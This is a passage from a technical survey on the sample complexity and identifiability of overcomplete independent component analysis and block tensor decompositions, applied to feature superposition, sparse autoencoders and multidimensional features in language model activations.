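Kofidis (2026), in *Beyond Tensor Probabilistic Independent Component Analysis*, proposes a looser definition of a block for brain imaging studies that look for sources shared by many subjects. The L rank-one parts of an (L, L, 1) term must all have the same vector in the third mode, such as a time course. Kofidis suggests instead allowing the time courses within a block to differ as long as they are statistically dependent, and requiring independence only between blocks.

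One proposal is to combine block terms with independent vector analysis, a method for several datasets in which each source may depend on its counterparts in the other datasets but not on the remaining sources. Techniques for estimating the number and sizes of block terms might then also work for groups of dependent sources. Kofidis cites a comparison on brain data that helps motivate the combination, in which independent vector analysis did better when the subjects' scores differed between datasets and a tensor method did better when the scores were proportional. It is still an open question how to define such a decomposition precisely, choose its block sizes and compute it.

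## Estimating how many samples recovery needs

The limits in the previous sections assume an exact cumulant, but an analyst must estimate it from N samples. The error in each entry shrinks as 1/√N. The error in a recovered direction is this error divided by the strength of the source's term in the cumulant, and that strength is small in an overcomplete mixture. Nearly parallel columns increase the error further. The number of samples needed can therefore range from a modest multiple of D to exponential in J.

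### From cumulant error to angle error

Suppose we already know every term of the fourth cumulant except κ₄(s)a^⊗4. We subtract the known terms from the estimated cumulant and look for the unit vector u at which the remaining polynomial is largest (or smallest, if κ₄(s) is negative). If u tilts away from a by a small angle θ, toward a perpendicular unit vector b, the true term falls from κ₄(s)|a|⁴ to about κ₄(s)|a|⁴(1 − 2θ²). The estimation error adds 4θE, where E is the error in the entry with three indices along a and one along b. The best fit is therefore at

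θ = E / (κ₄(s)|a|⁴).

If many sources contribute to every direction, whitened data are close to Gaussian and E has a standard deviation of about √(6/N). Combining all D − 1 perpendicular directions gives a typical angle error of

√(6(D − 1)/N) / (|κ₄(s)| |a|⁴).

This is a rough best case, since in practice we have to estimate the other terms too.

Very sparse sources have large cumulants, but these are harder to estimate. In 10,000 samples, a source with an activity rate of 1% is active about 100 times, give or take 10, so its estimated fourth moment is typically off by 10%. The fourth power of a ±1 coin is 1 in every sample, so its estimated fourth moment has no sampling error.

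### How the terms shrink as J grows

In whitened data, AAᵀ is the identity, so its trace is D. This trace is also the sum of the squared lengths of A's columns, so if all J columns have equal length, each has squared length D/J. Each term of the fourth cumulant then has size κ₄(s)(D/J)². With four times as many sources as measurements, each term is a sixteenth of its size in a square mixture.

The number of samples needed for a given angle error therefore grows as (J/D)⁴. For coins in ten measurements and an error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the best-case formula gives 86,000 samples with 20 sources and 1.4 million with 40.

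Higher orders need more samples. The estimated cumulant of order d along a unit vector has a variance of about d!/N for nearly Gaussian data, which is 24/N at order four and 720/N at order six. The terms also scale as (D/J)^(d/2), which shrinks faster at higher orders as J grows. A coin has a fourth cumulant of −2 and a sixth cumulant of 16, so with J = 4D its terms have sizes 0.125 and 0.25. The sixth-order term is twice as large, but its estimate has 30 times the variance, so detecting it as reliably as the fourth-order term takes 7.5 times as many samples.

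### Nearly parallel columns

If two unit columns are at an angle φ and their sources have the same fourth cumulant κ₄, the flattened cumulant has the eigenvalues κ₄(1 + cos²φ) and κ₄ sin²φ. At 18 degrees, the second is a twentieth of the first. If the sampling error is larger than the second eigenvalue, the two sources look like one.

Even if both eigenvalues are visible, each column's direction is hard to estimate. If we scale the columns to (1, θ₁) and (1, θ₂), the entries of the cumulant are w₁θ₁^k + w₂θ₂^k for k from 0 to 4, with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. We can move θ₁ slightly and adjust the other three unknowns so that the entries for k = 0, 1 and 2 stay the same. The entry for k = 3 then changes by only about φ² times the movement, where φ is the angle between the columns. The error in each direction is therefore roughly E/(κ₄φ²). Halving φ requires 16 times as many samples for the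 same accuracy, or 64 times if the error must also halve to keep the two estimates apart.

For a whole mixture, the corresponding measure is the smallest singular value σ of the matrix whose columns are the squares a_ja_jᵀ, written as vectors and scaled to length one. For two columns, σ is sin φ. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) notes that the number of samples needed often grows as an inverse power of such a singular value. One can estimate σ from the smallest distance between any column and the span of the others. Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* that σ lies between this distance divided by √J and the distance itself.

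Kruskal's uniqueness criterion has a similar quantitative version, which *The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods via conditioning of random matrices* (2020) restates. This version requires every set of k columns to have a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ, instead of only requiring linear independence. The decomposition of a slightly perturbed tensor is then close to that of the original tensor, with an error that grows polynomially with τ.

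### Ten sources in two dimensions

Xiao and colleagues show how expensive estimation can be even when almost everything about the mixture is known. In their equally spaced arrangement, the only unknown is a common rotation. The source density is the standard normal density multiplied by

1 + a(s⁴ − 6s² + 3)/24,

where a is the fourth cumulant and can be at most 4.

With ten sources, the columns are 18 degrees apart. Xiao and colleagues require an error below 4.5 degrees with a probability of at least 75%, whatever the true rotation. Since rotations 18 degrees apart are equivalent, a random guess would succeed half the time. For a = 4, they calculate that reaching this accuracy with the required probability takes at least about 60.3 million observations.

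These data are clearly not Gaussian. Their fourth cumulant is 0.6 along every unit vector, which is nearly four standard errors above zero with only 1,000 observations. But because the cumulant is the same in every direction, it contains no information about the rotation.

The lower bound comes from comparing two rotations half a spacing apart, which any estimator that meets the requirement can distinguish. The number of observations this takes depends on the squared Hellinger distance H² between the two densities, which is the integral of the squared difference between their square roots. Xiao and colleagues prove that the required sample size lies between 1/(4H²) and 64/H². For ten sources, H² is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the upper bound is about 15 billion observations.

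### Why the rotation is so well hidden

Let the columns have angles α_j, and let t be a unit vector at angle ψ. The cumulant of order k along t is

κ_k(s)(2/J)^(k/2) [cos^k(α₁ − ψ) + … + cos^k(α_J − ψ)].

For even k, the function cos^k(x) is a combination of the waves cos(mx) with m = k, k − 2, …, 0. Summing one of these waves over J angles spaced π/J apart gives zero unless m is a multiple of 2J. At even orders below 2J, only the constant term m = 0 has a nonzero sum, so the cumulant doesn't depend on the rotation. Odd cumulants are zero because the sources are symmetric.

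At order 2J one wave remains, but it is small. Its amplitude relative to the constant part is 2 divided by the binomial coefficient C(2J, J). This ratio is 1/10 for three sources and about 1/92,000 for ten.

The density of x has the same symmetry. At a fixed distance r from the origin, it varies with the angle only through waves with 2J and 4J peaks around the circle. For ten sources, all the information about the rotation is therefore in waves with 20 or 40 peaks. A sum of many small independent contributions has a very smooth density, so these waves weaken exponentially as J grows.

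Xiao and colleagues estimate the rotation by taking a weighted average of exp(2iJψ) over the observations, where ψ is now the angle of an observation, and dividing the phase of the average by 2J. Each observation's weight is the signed amplitude of the ripple at its distance, computed from the known model. The weights are needed because the ripple can change sign with r, so in an unweighted average its peaks at one distance can line up with its troughs at another and partly cancel. This estimator meets the requirement with 64/H² observations, so no estimator can need fewer than 1/256 as many.

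In simulations with three, four and five sources and about 0.5/H² observations, the weighted estimator succeeded in 75–78% of trials and the unweighted one in 48–65%. If 0.5/H² observations were also enough for ten sources, that would be about 120 million observations.

For a = 4, the proof and a numerical evaluation of its bounds show that each additional source eventually multiplies the required sample size by a factor between 4.6 and 10.7. The exact factor is an open problem, but calculations of H² for up to 56 sources suggest it is near the upper end. For a = 1, the same calculations give a factor of about 50. Gaussian noise as strong as the signal has the same effect as reducing a from 4 to 1.

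The two rotations can also be hard to distinguish for other symmetric sources, and Xiao and colleagues bound how well one can do so. For 30 coins with Gaussian noise making up half the variance, their bound implies that the same accuracy takes at least 12 million observations.

If the columns are unevenly spaced in a known way, the covariance usually differs between directions and reveals the rotation with far fewer samples. This requires knowing the columns' relative directions and lengths in advance, and an analyst facing an unknown mixture doesn't know them.

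### Why more measurements help

In *The More, the Merrier*, Anderson, Belkin and colleagues (2013) proved an earlier lower bound for any fixed number of measurements. With high probability, k² random directions contain two disjoint subsets that can serve as the columns of two mixtures with almost the same distribution. In their construction, the sources are scaled Poisson variables and the measurements contain Gaussian noise.

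They derive this from the problem of separating a mixture of Gaussians, in which each sample comes from one of several bell-shaped clusters. If we add up a Poisson-distributed number of samples, the numbers that come from each cluster are independent Poisson variables. The sum is then a linear mixture of independent sources, and the columns of the mixing matrix are the cluster centres. Mixing matrices are therefore hard to tell apart when the cluster configurations they come from are.

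The difference between the two distributions shrinks exponentially in (k/log k)^(1/D). With k = 1,000, this expression is 12 for D = 2 measurements but only 1.6 for D = 10, so the bound is very weak when D is large.

Anderson and colleagues show that, in high dimensions, almost any mixing matrix is well enough conditioned for recovery from a polynomial number of samples. They take an arbitrary matrix with D(D − 1)/2 columns and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε to every entry. The smallest singular value of the matrix of squares is then above ε²/D⁷, except with a probability proportional to 1/D. For D = 10 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is only 10⁻⁹, so the result shows how the difficulty grows with D but doesn't help choose a sample size.

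### Guarantees for well-conditioned mixtures

Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, gave what they believe to be the first polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete ICA with a finite-sample guarantee. Their method uses derivatives of the logarithm of the characteristic function at random points, rather than at zero, where they give the cumulants. The derivative tensors at different points contain the same terms a_j^⊗4 with different weights, so two of them are enough to find the squares a_ja_jᵀ as eigenvectors by simultaneous diagonalisation.

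Using fourth derivatives, the method can handle up to D(D + 1)/2 sources, as long as the squares are linearly independent and each source has a nonzero cumulant of some order above four. It also tolerates Gaussian noise with an unknown covariance. The mixture of three coins in two measurements meets these conditions, with σ = 0.54, even though its fourth cumulant does not determine the columns. The method can still recover them because derivatives away from zero contain information from all the higher cumulants.

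The number of samples needed is polynomial in J, 1/σ and the inverse of the desired error, among other quantities, but the degree grows with the order of the cumulants involved. In the example with ten sources in the plane, the powers of the columns are linearly independent only from the ninth onwards, so the method needs derivatives of order 18 and a bound on the sources' moments beyond order 20. The smallest singular value of the matrix of ninth powers is 0.14, and the guarantee contains at least the 21st power of its inverse, about 10¹⁸. This is consistent with the lower bound of 60 million but far above it.

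*Max vs Min* (2014) describes the existing polynomial-time algorithms as impractical in moderately high dimensions, even for square mixing, because their running time and sample size depend strongly on D and on the conditioning of A.

Algebraic results on generic matrices show only that σ is almost never zero. Smoothed analysis bounds how small σ is likely to be after a small random perturbation of an arbitrary matrix. *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (2013) proves such a bound for products of two independently perturbed sets of vectors. Cumulants contain squares, where both factors share the same perturbation. Bhaskara and colleagues developed a method that covers this case.

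FOOBI builds its equations from the individual eigenvectors of the flattened cumulant. If two eigenvalues are almost equal, a tiny error in the tensor can rotate their eigenvectors into each other and change all the equations, even though the span of the eigenvectors hardly changes. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that the recovered directions still stay close to the true ones. This holds for up to cD² randomly perturbed directions, for some constant c, if the total error in the tensor is below a small polynomial in 1/D, the size of the random perturbation and the desired accuracy. Sampling errors fall like 1/√N, so this bound corresponds to a polynomial number of samples when the sources have enough moments.

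### Explicit rates

*Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin, 2014) gives the number of samples needed as an explicit power of the number of sources, J, when the columns are nearly orthogonal to each other, as random directions in high dimensions are. If J is close to D² and the analyst already has a rough estimate of each column, about J^2.5 samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Without initial estimates, the result covers only J proportional to D and requires about J³ samples.

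For sparse sources with s active on average, and again with rough initial estimates, the number falls to about

max(sJ, s²J²/D³).

With D = 100 and J = 1,000, the estimate is on the order of a million samples if all the sources are active at once, but only 10,000 if ten are. Sparsity can therefore offset much of the increase in samples that overcompleteness requires.

However, part of the error does not disappear with more data. The algorithm estimates one column at a time, and because the columns are not exactly orthogonal, the other columns shift each estimate slightly. For fourth-order tensors this error is about √(J/D³), again up to logarithmic factors, or 0.03 in the same example.

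Auddy and Yuan (2023) show in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* that, for square mixing, the best estimator needs a number of samples N proportional to D/ε² to reach an error of ε. This assumes whitened data and sources whose fourth cumulants are bounded away from zero. The usual approach of maximising the sample fourth cumulant fails if N is much smaller than D², because it then returns a vector almost perpendicular to every column of the mixing matrix.

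A single observation can cause this failure. Whitened observations have a squared length of about D, so in the direction of any one observation, that observation alone adds about D²/N to the average fourth power. If N is well below D², this creates a false peak higher than those of the sources.

The optimal estimator avoids false peaks by using a more robust average of the fourth powers, but it must compute this average for a number of directions that grows exponentially with D. Auddy and Yuan prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, no algorithm based on polynomials of degree up to about log D can succeed with fewer than roughly D² samples. They also construct an efficient algorithm that reaches this limit. It finds a starting point using random combinations of the tensor's slices, then refines it with the iterations of FastICA, a standard algorithm for maximising the fourth cumulant. With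 1,000 measurements and an error of 0.1, the statistical limit is on the order of 100,000 samples and the computational limit is on the order of a million.

Ribot and colleagues give a bound for square mixing that shows how the number of samples needed grows with the order. If the data have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the error in the sample moment of order d along the worst direction is about √(D/N) + D^(d/2)/N for D measurements and N samples. With 100 measurements, keeping the second term below one takes more than 10,000 samples at order four and more than a million at order six. To get the error in the estimated rotation, they divide the moment error by a constant that measures how sharply the fit worsens away from the true rotation.

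The table shows which mixtures each result covers.

| Result | Sources and measurements | Mixing matrix | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | D = 2, J grows | Equally spaced, only the rotation unknown | Exponential in J |
| Anderson and colleagues, lower bound | D fixed, J grows | Certain subsets of random directions, with noise | More than any polynomial in J |
| Goyal and colleagues | J up to D(D + 1)/2 at order four | Well-conditioned squares | Polynomial |
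| Anandkumar and colleagues | J close to D² | Nearly orthogonal columns, roughly known | About J^2.5 |
| Auddy and Yuan | J = D | Orthogonal after whitening | D/ε², and at least about D² for efficient algorithms |

### Working without the full tensor

The number of entries in a fourth cumulant grows like D⁴, but many algorithms only need to multiply the cumulant by vectors. For N samples with mean zero and sample covariance Σ, multiplying the estimated cumulant by u in three of its modes gives the average of (uᵀx)³x over the samples, minus 3(uᵀΣu)Σu. This takes about ND multiplications and doesn't require forming the tensor.

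*Tensor decomposition for Independent Component Analysis* (Denarié, 2022) uses this kind of shortcut in two algorithms whose computation grows linearly with the number of signals instead of with its fourth power. On artificial mixtures of four signals, both converged in less time than FastICA and gave estimates of similar quality. With more sources, FastICA and one of the two algorithms had trouble converging, while the other, a fixed-point iteration for rank-one terms, still needed about the same number of iterations.

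Overcomplete methods such as FOOBI need the eigenvectors of the flattened cumulant. Standard routines can compute these using only the flattened cumulant's products with symmetric matrices M. A similar formula gives each product as the average of (xᵀMx)xxᵀ minus (tr(MΣ)Σ + 2ΣMΣ). The eigenvectors still take up a D by D matrix for every nonzero eigenvalue. These shortcuts save memory and computing time, but they use the same estimated cumulant, so they don't change the number of samples needed.

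### Samples for subspaces

With R groups of dimension L, the trace argument gives each column a squared length of D/(RL), so blocks shrink in the same way as single directions. Their strength also depends on the eigenvalue of the flattened core that is smallest in magnitude. For a source on a circle, scaled so that each component has variance one, the eigenvalues are −2, −1 and −1, while a coin has the single eigenvalue −2. The weakest part of the circular source's signal is therefore half as strong as the coin's. If two subspaces contain vectors at a small angle φ to each other, the squares of these vectors nearly coincide, and the same factor of sin²φ appears as for two nearly parallel columns.

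These are rough estimates, and none of the guarantees above gives a sample bound for an overcomplete sum of blocks. Kileel and Pereira's simulations with sampled data used the model where each sample lies in a single subspace.

The closest theoretical result also concerns that model. Bhaskara and colleagues consider a set of points in which a fraction lie on one L-dimensional subspace and the rest are scattered. An earlier algorithm samples slightly fewer than D points at random. If more than L of them lie on the subspace, those points are linearly dependent, whereas scattered points generally are not. The algorithm works if the fraction of points on the subspace is above L/D.

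Bhaskara and colleagues apply the same idea to the squares xxᵀ, which lowers the required fraction to L(L + 1)/(D(D + 1)). For a plane in ten dimensions, the fraction falls from 20% to 5.5%. The method needs polynomially many points and tolerates small errors in them. But the proof assumes that every scattered point is randomly perturbed in all D directions, which would move points off any second subspace. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery of one subspace among scattered points, but not of several subspaces at once.

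## Applying the conditions to neural network activations

Researchers call it superposition when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual toy model, which is the overcomplete mixing model from the first section with features as the sources. The theory applies to activations to the extent that real features add linearly, are non-Gaussian and fall into independent groups, and the independence condition is the most problematic of these.

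### Evidence for multidimensional features

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. An SAE that uses few latents per input represents a plane badly, because it has to cover the plane with many similar directions so that at least one is close to any given point.

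Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this weakness to search for planes. They grouped latents with similar directions in SAEs for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then reconstructed the activations from each group's latents alone and looked at pairs of principal components. Three of the GPT-2 groups showed circles, with the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around them. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

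To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did better with months. They then moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly despite having a circle, so finding a circle does not prove that a model uses it to calculate.

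This is good evidence that multidimensional features exist, but not that they are common. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents and write that it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable examples.

The circles probably need three dimensions rather than two. In GPT-2, the first principal component of each group measures intensity, which changes the radius of the circle, so the shape is closer to a cone. Even a perfect circle spans three dimensions if its centre is away from the origin, because the feature contributes nothing on inputs where it is off. The weekdays occupy seven points rather than a continuous circle, but this doesn't affect the fourth cumulant, because seven equally spaced and equally frequent points have the same cumulants as a full circle up to order six.

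### Ceilings at network sizes

Counting does not rule out recovering many planes. The table applies the upper limits from the section on uniqueness to the activation sizes of GPT-2 small (768) and Mistral 7B (4,096).

| | D = 768 | D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct entries of the fourth cumulant | 14.6 billion | 11.7 trillion |
| Memory for these entries, at four bytes each | 58 GB | 47 TB |
| Ceiling on planes from counting parameters | 9.5 million | 1.4 billion |
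| Ceiling on planes from flattening | 98,432 | 2.8 million |
| Planes for which uniqueness is proved, if generic | 73,536 | 2.1 million |

The last row comes from the argument that gave ten planes for ten measurements.

Each figure is the largest number of planes that an exact fourth cumulant could separate if the groups were independent and the planes were in general position. The figures don't predict how many planes a network contains, and it may contain none. The ceilings fall quickly as the groups grow. For three-dimensional features such as the cones, the flattening ceiling at D = 768 is 49,216.

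These ceilings are unlikely to be the main obstacle. SAEs for GPT-2 often have 16,384 latents. Even if each were a separate direction, their squares would take up less than 6% of the 295,296 available dimensions.

Memory is also manageable if the number of planes is moderate, because an analyst can find the eigenvectors of the flattened cumulant without storing the tensor. A thousand planes produce 3,000 eigenvectors, which take 3.5 GB at D = 768 and about 100 GB at D = 4,096. The best-case formula in the previous section gives a sample size of about two million activations for 7,680 single directions in 768 dimensions, if each feature is on 1% of the time and an error of 0.05 radians is acceptable.

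### Additivity and the size of activations

The mixing model requires activations to be sums of feature contributions. SAEs make the same assumption and reconstruct activations fairly well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports that SAEs using 64 of 16,384 latents at a time explain 89% of the variance in one layer of GPT-2. There is no reason to expect the remaining 11% to be independent Gaussian noise, which would not affect the exact fourth cumulant. It could contain rare features or structure that isn't additive.

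A more specific problem is that the norm, or length, of the activation vector varies between tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes). *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that some tokens have activations with very large norms. A token with ten times the usual norm contributes 10,000 times as much to the fourth moment, so a few such tokens can dominate the estimate.

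Varying norms would be a problem even with unlimited data. Suppose x = σy, where y has mean zero and follows the mixing model, and σ is an independent random scale. Then

κ₄(x) = E[σ⁴]κ₄(y) + Var(σ²)G,

where G has the entries Σ_ijΣ_kl + Σ_ikΣ_jl + Σ_ilΣ_jk and Σ is the covariance of y. The flattened form of G sends M to tr(MΣ)Σ + 2ΣMΣ, which is invertible whenever Σ is. The flattened cumulant of x therefore generally has full rank, however few sources y contains. Every method that starts from the span of its eigenvectors would fail.

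Liu and Han divide each activation by its norm before running ICA. This removes σ, but it also makes each feature's contribution depend on all the other features that are on, so the result follows the mixing model only approximately. The approximation is good when many features are on at once, because the norm of y then varies little.

### Sparsity and kurtosis

Non-Gaussianity is the easiest condition to meet. The kurtosis of a variable with mean zero is E[s⁴]/E[s²]². It is 3 for a Gaussian and 1/p for the first section's sparse source, which is on with probability p. At unit variance, the fourth cumulant is the kurtosis minus 3, so sparse features have large positive fourth cumulants.

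The survey by Shi and colleagues describes a toy model that gives a theoretical reason to expect this of features in superposition in particular. In the model, a network with limited width allocates dimensions to independent features. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if the kurtosis is above 3, but if it is below 3, each feature gets a full dimension or none. So features that share dimensions in this model have positive fourth cumulants, and since the signs all agree, FOOBI can restrict its search to rotations. The threshold depends on the model's quadratic loss, so it may not hold for trained networks.

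Sparsity also changes the cumulant of a circular feature. If the unit circle is on with probability p and the feature is zero otherwise, its fourth cumulant along any unit vector in the plane is

3p/8 − 3p²/4.

This is −3/8 when the feature is always on, as before, zero at p = 1/2, and positive for smaller p. At p = 0.01, the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance is 147.

The limited data are consistent with this picture. Liu and Han found that the decoder directions of public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random directions, although the SAEs were not trained to find non-Gaussian directions. Varying token norms alone would not explain the difference, since they affect random directions too.

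Activations are not sparse enough for moments to be used instead of cumulants. If 64 independent features of equal variance were active at a time, pairs of features would contribute about 190 times as much to the fourth moment as individual features do.

### Features that share a gate

Independence is a much stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. Suppose that two features share a gate g, which is 1 with probability p = 0.01 and 0 otherwise. When the gate is on, each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The features are uncorrelated, because their product is as often positive as negative. But both squares equal g, so E[s₁²s₂²] = p and

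κ₁₁₂₂ = p − p² = 0.0099,

κ₁₁₁₁ = κ₂₂₂₂ = p − 3p² = 0.0097.

The cross-cumulant is larger than the features' own cumulants. The pair is also irreducible in the sense of ISA. It takes five possible values, (0, 0) and the four combinations of signs. If a linear map could split the pair into two independent parts, multiplying the number of values each part takes would give five, which is impossible because five is prime and each part takes at least two values. ISA therefore puts both features in one block.

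In this example, a fourth cumulant estimated with any realistic sampling error would make the block look like two independent sources along the diagonals of the plane, neither of which is an original feature. This is because the combinations (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are never nonzero together, and each has a fourth cumulant of 0.0197, while their cross-cumulant is only −0.0001. If the values were Gaussian with equal variance instead of ±1, no pair of directions would stand out, as in the common-scale model from the section on blocks.

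For features that are on together less often, let q be the probability that both are on. If their signs are still random, then

κ₁₁₂₂ = q − p².

For rare features, the ratio of the cross-cumulant to a feature's own cumulant is roughly q/p, the probability that one feature is on given that the other is. If this probability is 10% and p = 0.01, the cross-cumulant is 0.0009, or about 9% of each feature's own cumulant. Features that are never on together are also dependent, but their cross-cumulant is only −0.0001, so the dependence is hard to detect.

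Blocks therefore group features that activate together, which may not be the features with similar meanings. For example, a feature for legal language and a feature for a certain punctuation style could form a block if they usually appear in the same documents, and two features for similar concepts could fall into different blocks if they rarely appear together.

Engels and colleagues avoid this with a different definition of irreducibility. They look only at inputs where the feature is active, and call the feature reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent on those inputs, or into parts that are never active together. By this definition the gated pair is reducible, because the two signs are independent whenever the gate is on. This definition is probably closer to what people mean by a single feature. But a cumulant averages over all inputs, so an analyst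 can apply the definition only after finding a candidate subspace and working out when it is active.

### Hierarchy and chains of dependence

Many features are special cases of others. Suppose a parent feature, such as "animal", is on for 5% of inputs, and a child feature, such as "dog", is on for 1% and only when the parent is. With random signs, their cross-cumulant is 0.01 − 0.01 · 0.05 = 0.0095, almost as large as the child's own fourth cumulant of 0.0097. ISA therefore has to put them in the same group, along with the parent's other children, since each of those also depends on the parent.

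A parent with 20 children would form a 21-dimensional group, and the flattening ceiling at D = 768 would fall to 1,278 groups of that size. Chains of dependence also enlarge groups. If A depends on B and B depends on C, all three belong to one group even if A and C are independent. If the topic of a text influences every feature, the only exact decomposition is an uninformative one with everything in a single group.

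Features that take only positive values when on, as SAE latents do, are also correlated if they tend to appear together. In the extreme case, two features are always on together, with values in a fixed ratio. They then contribute only one combination of their directions to the activations, so no method that uses the activations alone can separate them.

Real dependence may be weaker than in these examples. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, ran ICA on 300-dimensional word embeddings, which assign a fixed vector to each word, and computed E[s_i²s_j²] for pairs of components. Since the components are uncorrelated and have variance one, subtracting 1 gives the cross-cumulant. It was about 1 for strongly dependent pairs, such as a component about dishes and one about beer, compared with 99 for the gated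 pair scaled to variance one. If features are either on or off, a cross-cumulant of 1 means that the two are on together twice as often as they would be if independent.

In these embeddings, more dependent components tended to be more related in meaning. A language model compared the components' top words and judged a component more closely related to its most dependent partner in 69% of cases, and to a nearly independent one in 27%. In a language model's activations, the same statistic would also depend on the analyst's choice of texts.

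To keep the groups small, an analyst has to tolerate some dependence between them. The exact uniqueness theorems then no longer apply, and we need to know how much the recovered subspaces change when the groups are slightly dependent. None of the guarantees in the earlier sections covers this kind of error for overcomplete blocks.

### Methods limited to D dimensions

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) accept some dependence and set a threshold for it. They assume that features come in independent groups, that at most one feature per group is active at a time, and that each group has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. The features can outnumber the dimensions, but the dimensions of the subspaces add up to D.

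Their method rotates the activations, divides the new coordinates into subspaces and measures the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. It chooses the rotation that makes these distances small, because points in a subspace that holds one group lie along a few lines and have close neighbours, while points in a subspace that mixes parts of two groups spread out. The method starts with many small subspaces and merges two of them when their mutual information stays above the threshold, so the analyst does not need to know the subspaces' dimensions in advance.

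In a toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, the method correctly found two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group of 20 features. For GPT-2, Huang and Hahn used five tests based on circuits that other researchers had already identified. They replaced the activation in one subspace at a time and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method's average score was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five baselines and 0.21 for a random rotation.

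This suggests that some variables in GPT-2 have their own subspaces, though the method is not guaranteed to find them. If the groups were exactly independent, the uniqueness theorem of Gutch and Theis would apply, since the mixture is not overcomplete. The theorem would not require the subspaces to be orthogonal in the original activation space.

The method resembles ISA in its aim but doesn't use cumulants. As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply cumulant tensors or block term decompositions to the activations of a language model. The closest work uses ordinary ICA. Liu and Han ran an improved version of FastICA on one million activations per layer from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5. Dividing by the norm and accepting fits in which 95% of the components had converged raised the number of usable GPT-2 layers from 2 to 10 out of 12.

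Many of the components matched SAE latents, and they did about as well as SAEs in tests that predict a concept from a few components. But FastICA returns at most D directions, which are orthogonal after whitening, so it cannot return most columns of an overcomplete mixture. A match with an SAE latent is therefore evidence for that direction, but does not show that ICA has found the whole mixture.

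### Sparsity instead of independence

SAEs can have more latents than dimensions because they rely on sparsity. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that sparsity can make the directions unique without any independence. Suppose that every activation is an exact combination of at most k directions with nonnegative weights. The theorem has two main conditions:

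- Any combination of up to 2k directions has a length of at least a fixed fraction of the length of its coefficient vector. Different sparse combinations then give different activations.
- Every set of k features occurs with sufficiently varied values.

Any other dictionary that meets the first condition and fits exactly must then use more features per input, have more directions in total, or use at least 2k features on some inputs. The combinations must occur, but how often doesn't matter, so features can be correlated. By a second theorem, a dictionary that is too small recovers the most common features first, as long as each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. Hierarchies violate this condition, but a third theorem covers them with an adjustment.

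The theory predicts that features persist as SAEs grow. In tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. When SAEs were trained on different kinds of data, 26% to 59% of their features matched, depending on the pair. These results support the view that many learned directions are properties of the model. The remaining directions could be errors, but they could also belong to planes.

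*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for a variant of the SAE. Under the paper's model of the data, if another dictionary explains the same data, each true feature is approximately a combination of its own separate set of directions in that dictionary.

These theorems concern single directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the approach to subspaces and explain why ordinary SAEs break them up. An SAE that uses one latent at a time needs 32 directions to cover a circle with an error of at most a tenth of the radius. They prove that for a feature of dimension L, with at most k latents active at a time, the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((L−k)/k), where ε is the relative error.

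Allowing enough latents for an exact reconstruction does not solve the problem if training penalises the sum of the activations. For a point on the unit circle halfway between two perpendicular directions, the sum is 1.41 when the SAE uses both directions, but only 1 when it has a latent for that point. Adding directions can therefore lower the penalty even when two are enough.

Their alternative gives each unit a small subspace, keeps only the few most active units for each input and penalises unnecessary dimensions. In Mistral 7B, 77 latents of an ordinary SAE responded to the names of months, compared with eight of this method's subspaces. The twelve months formed a complete ring within the dominant subspace. In GPT-2, the method was better at predicting the members of a concept family from a few coordinates but worse at reconstructing the activations.

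Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the correct subspace minimises their objective when there is only one feature. For several features, they assume that at most s are on at once and that unit vectors from different subspaces have inner products of at most μ, with

s < ½(1 + 1/μ).

This condition is hard to satisfy at network sizes. By the Welch bound, some pair among 16,384 unit vectors in 768 dimensions must have an inner product of at least 0.035, which limits s to at most 14. The SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues use 64 latents at a time. Recovery may still be possible, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Shi and colleagues point out that other conditions on the directions allow more active features. Reading the features' values from a known dictionary is easier. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for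 random directions and typical inputs, D only has to grow like s log J.

### A test with known subspaces

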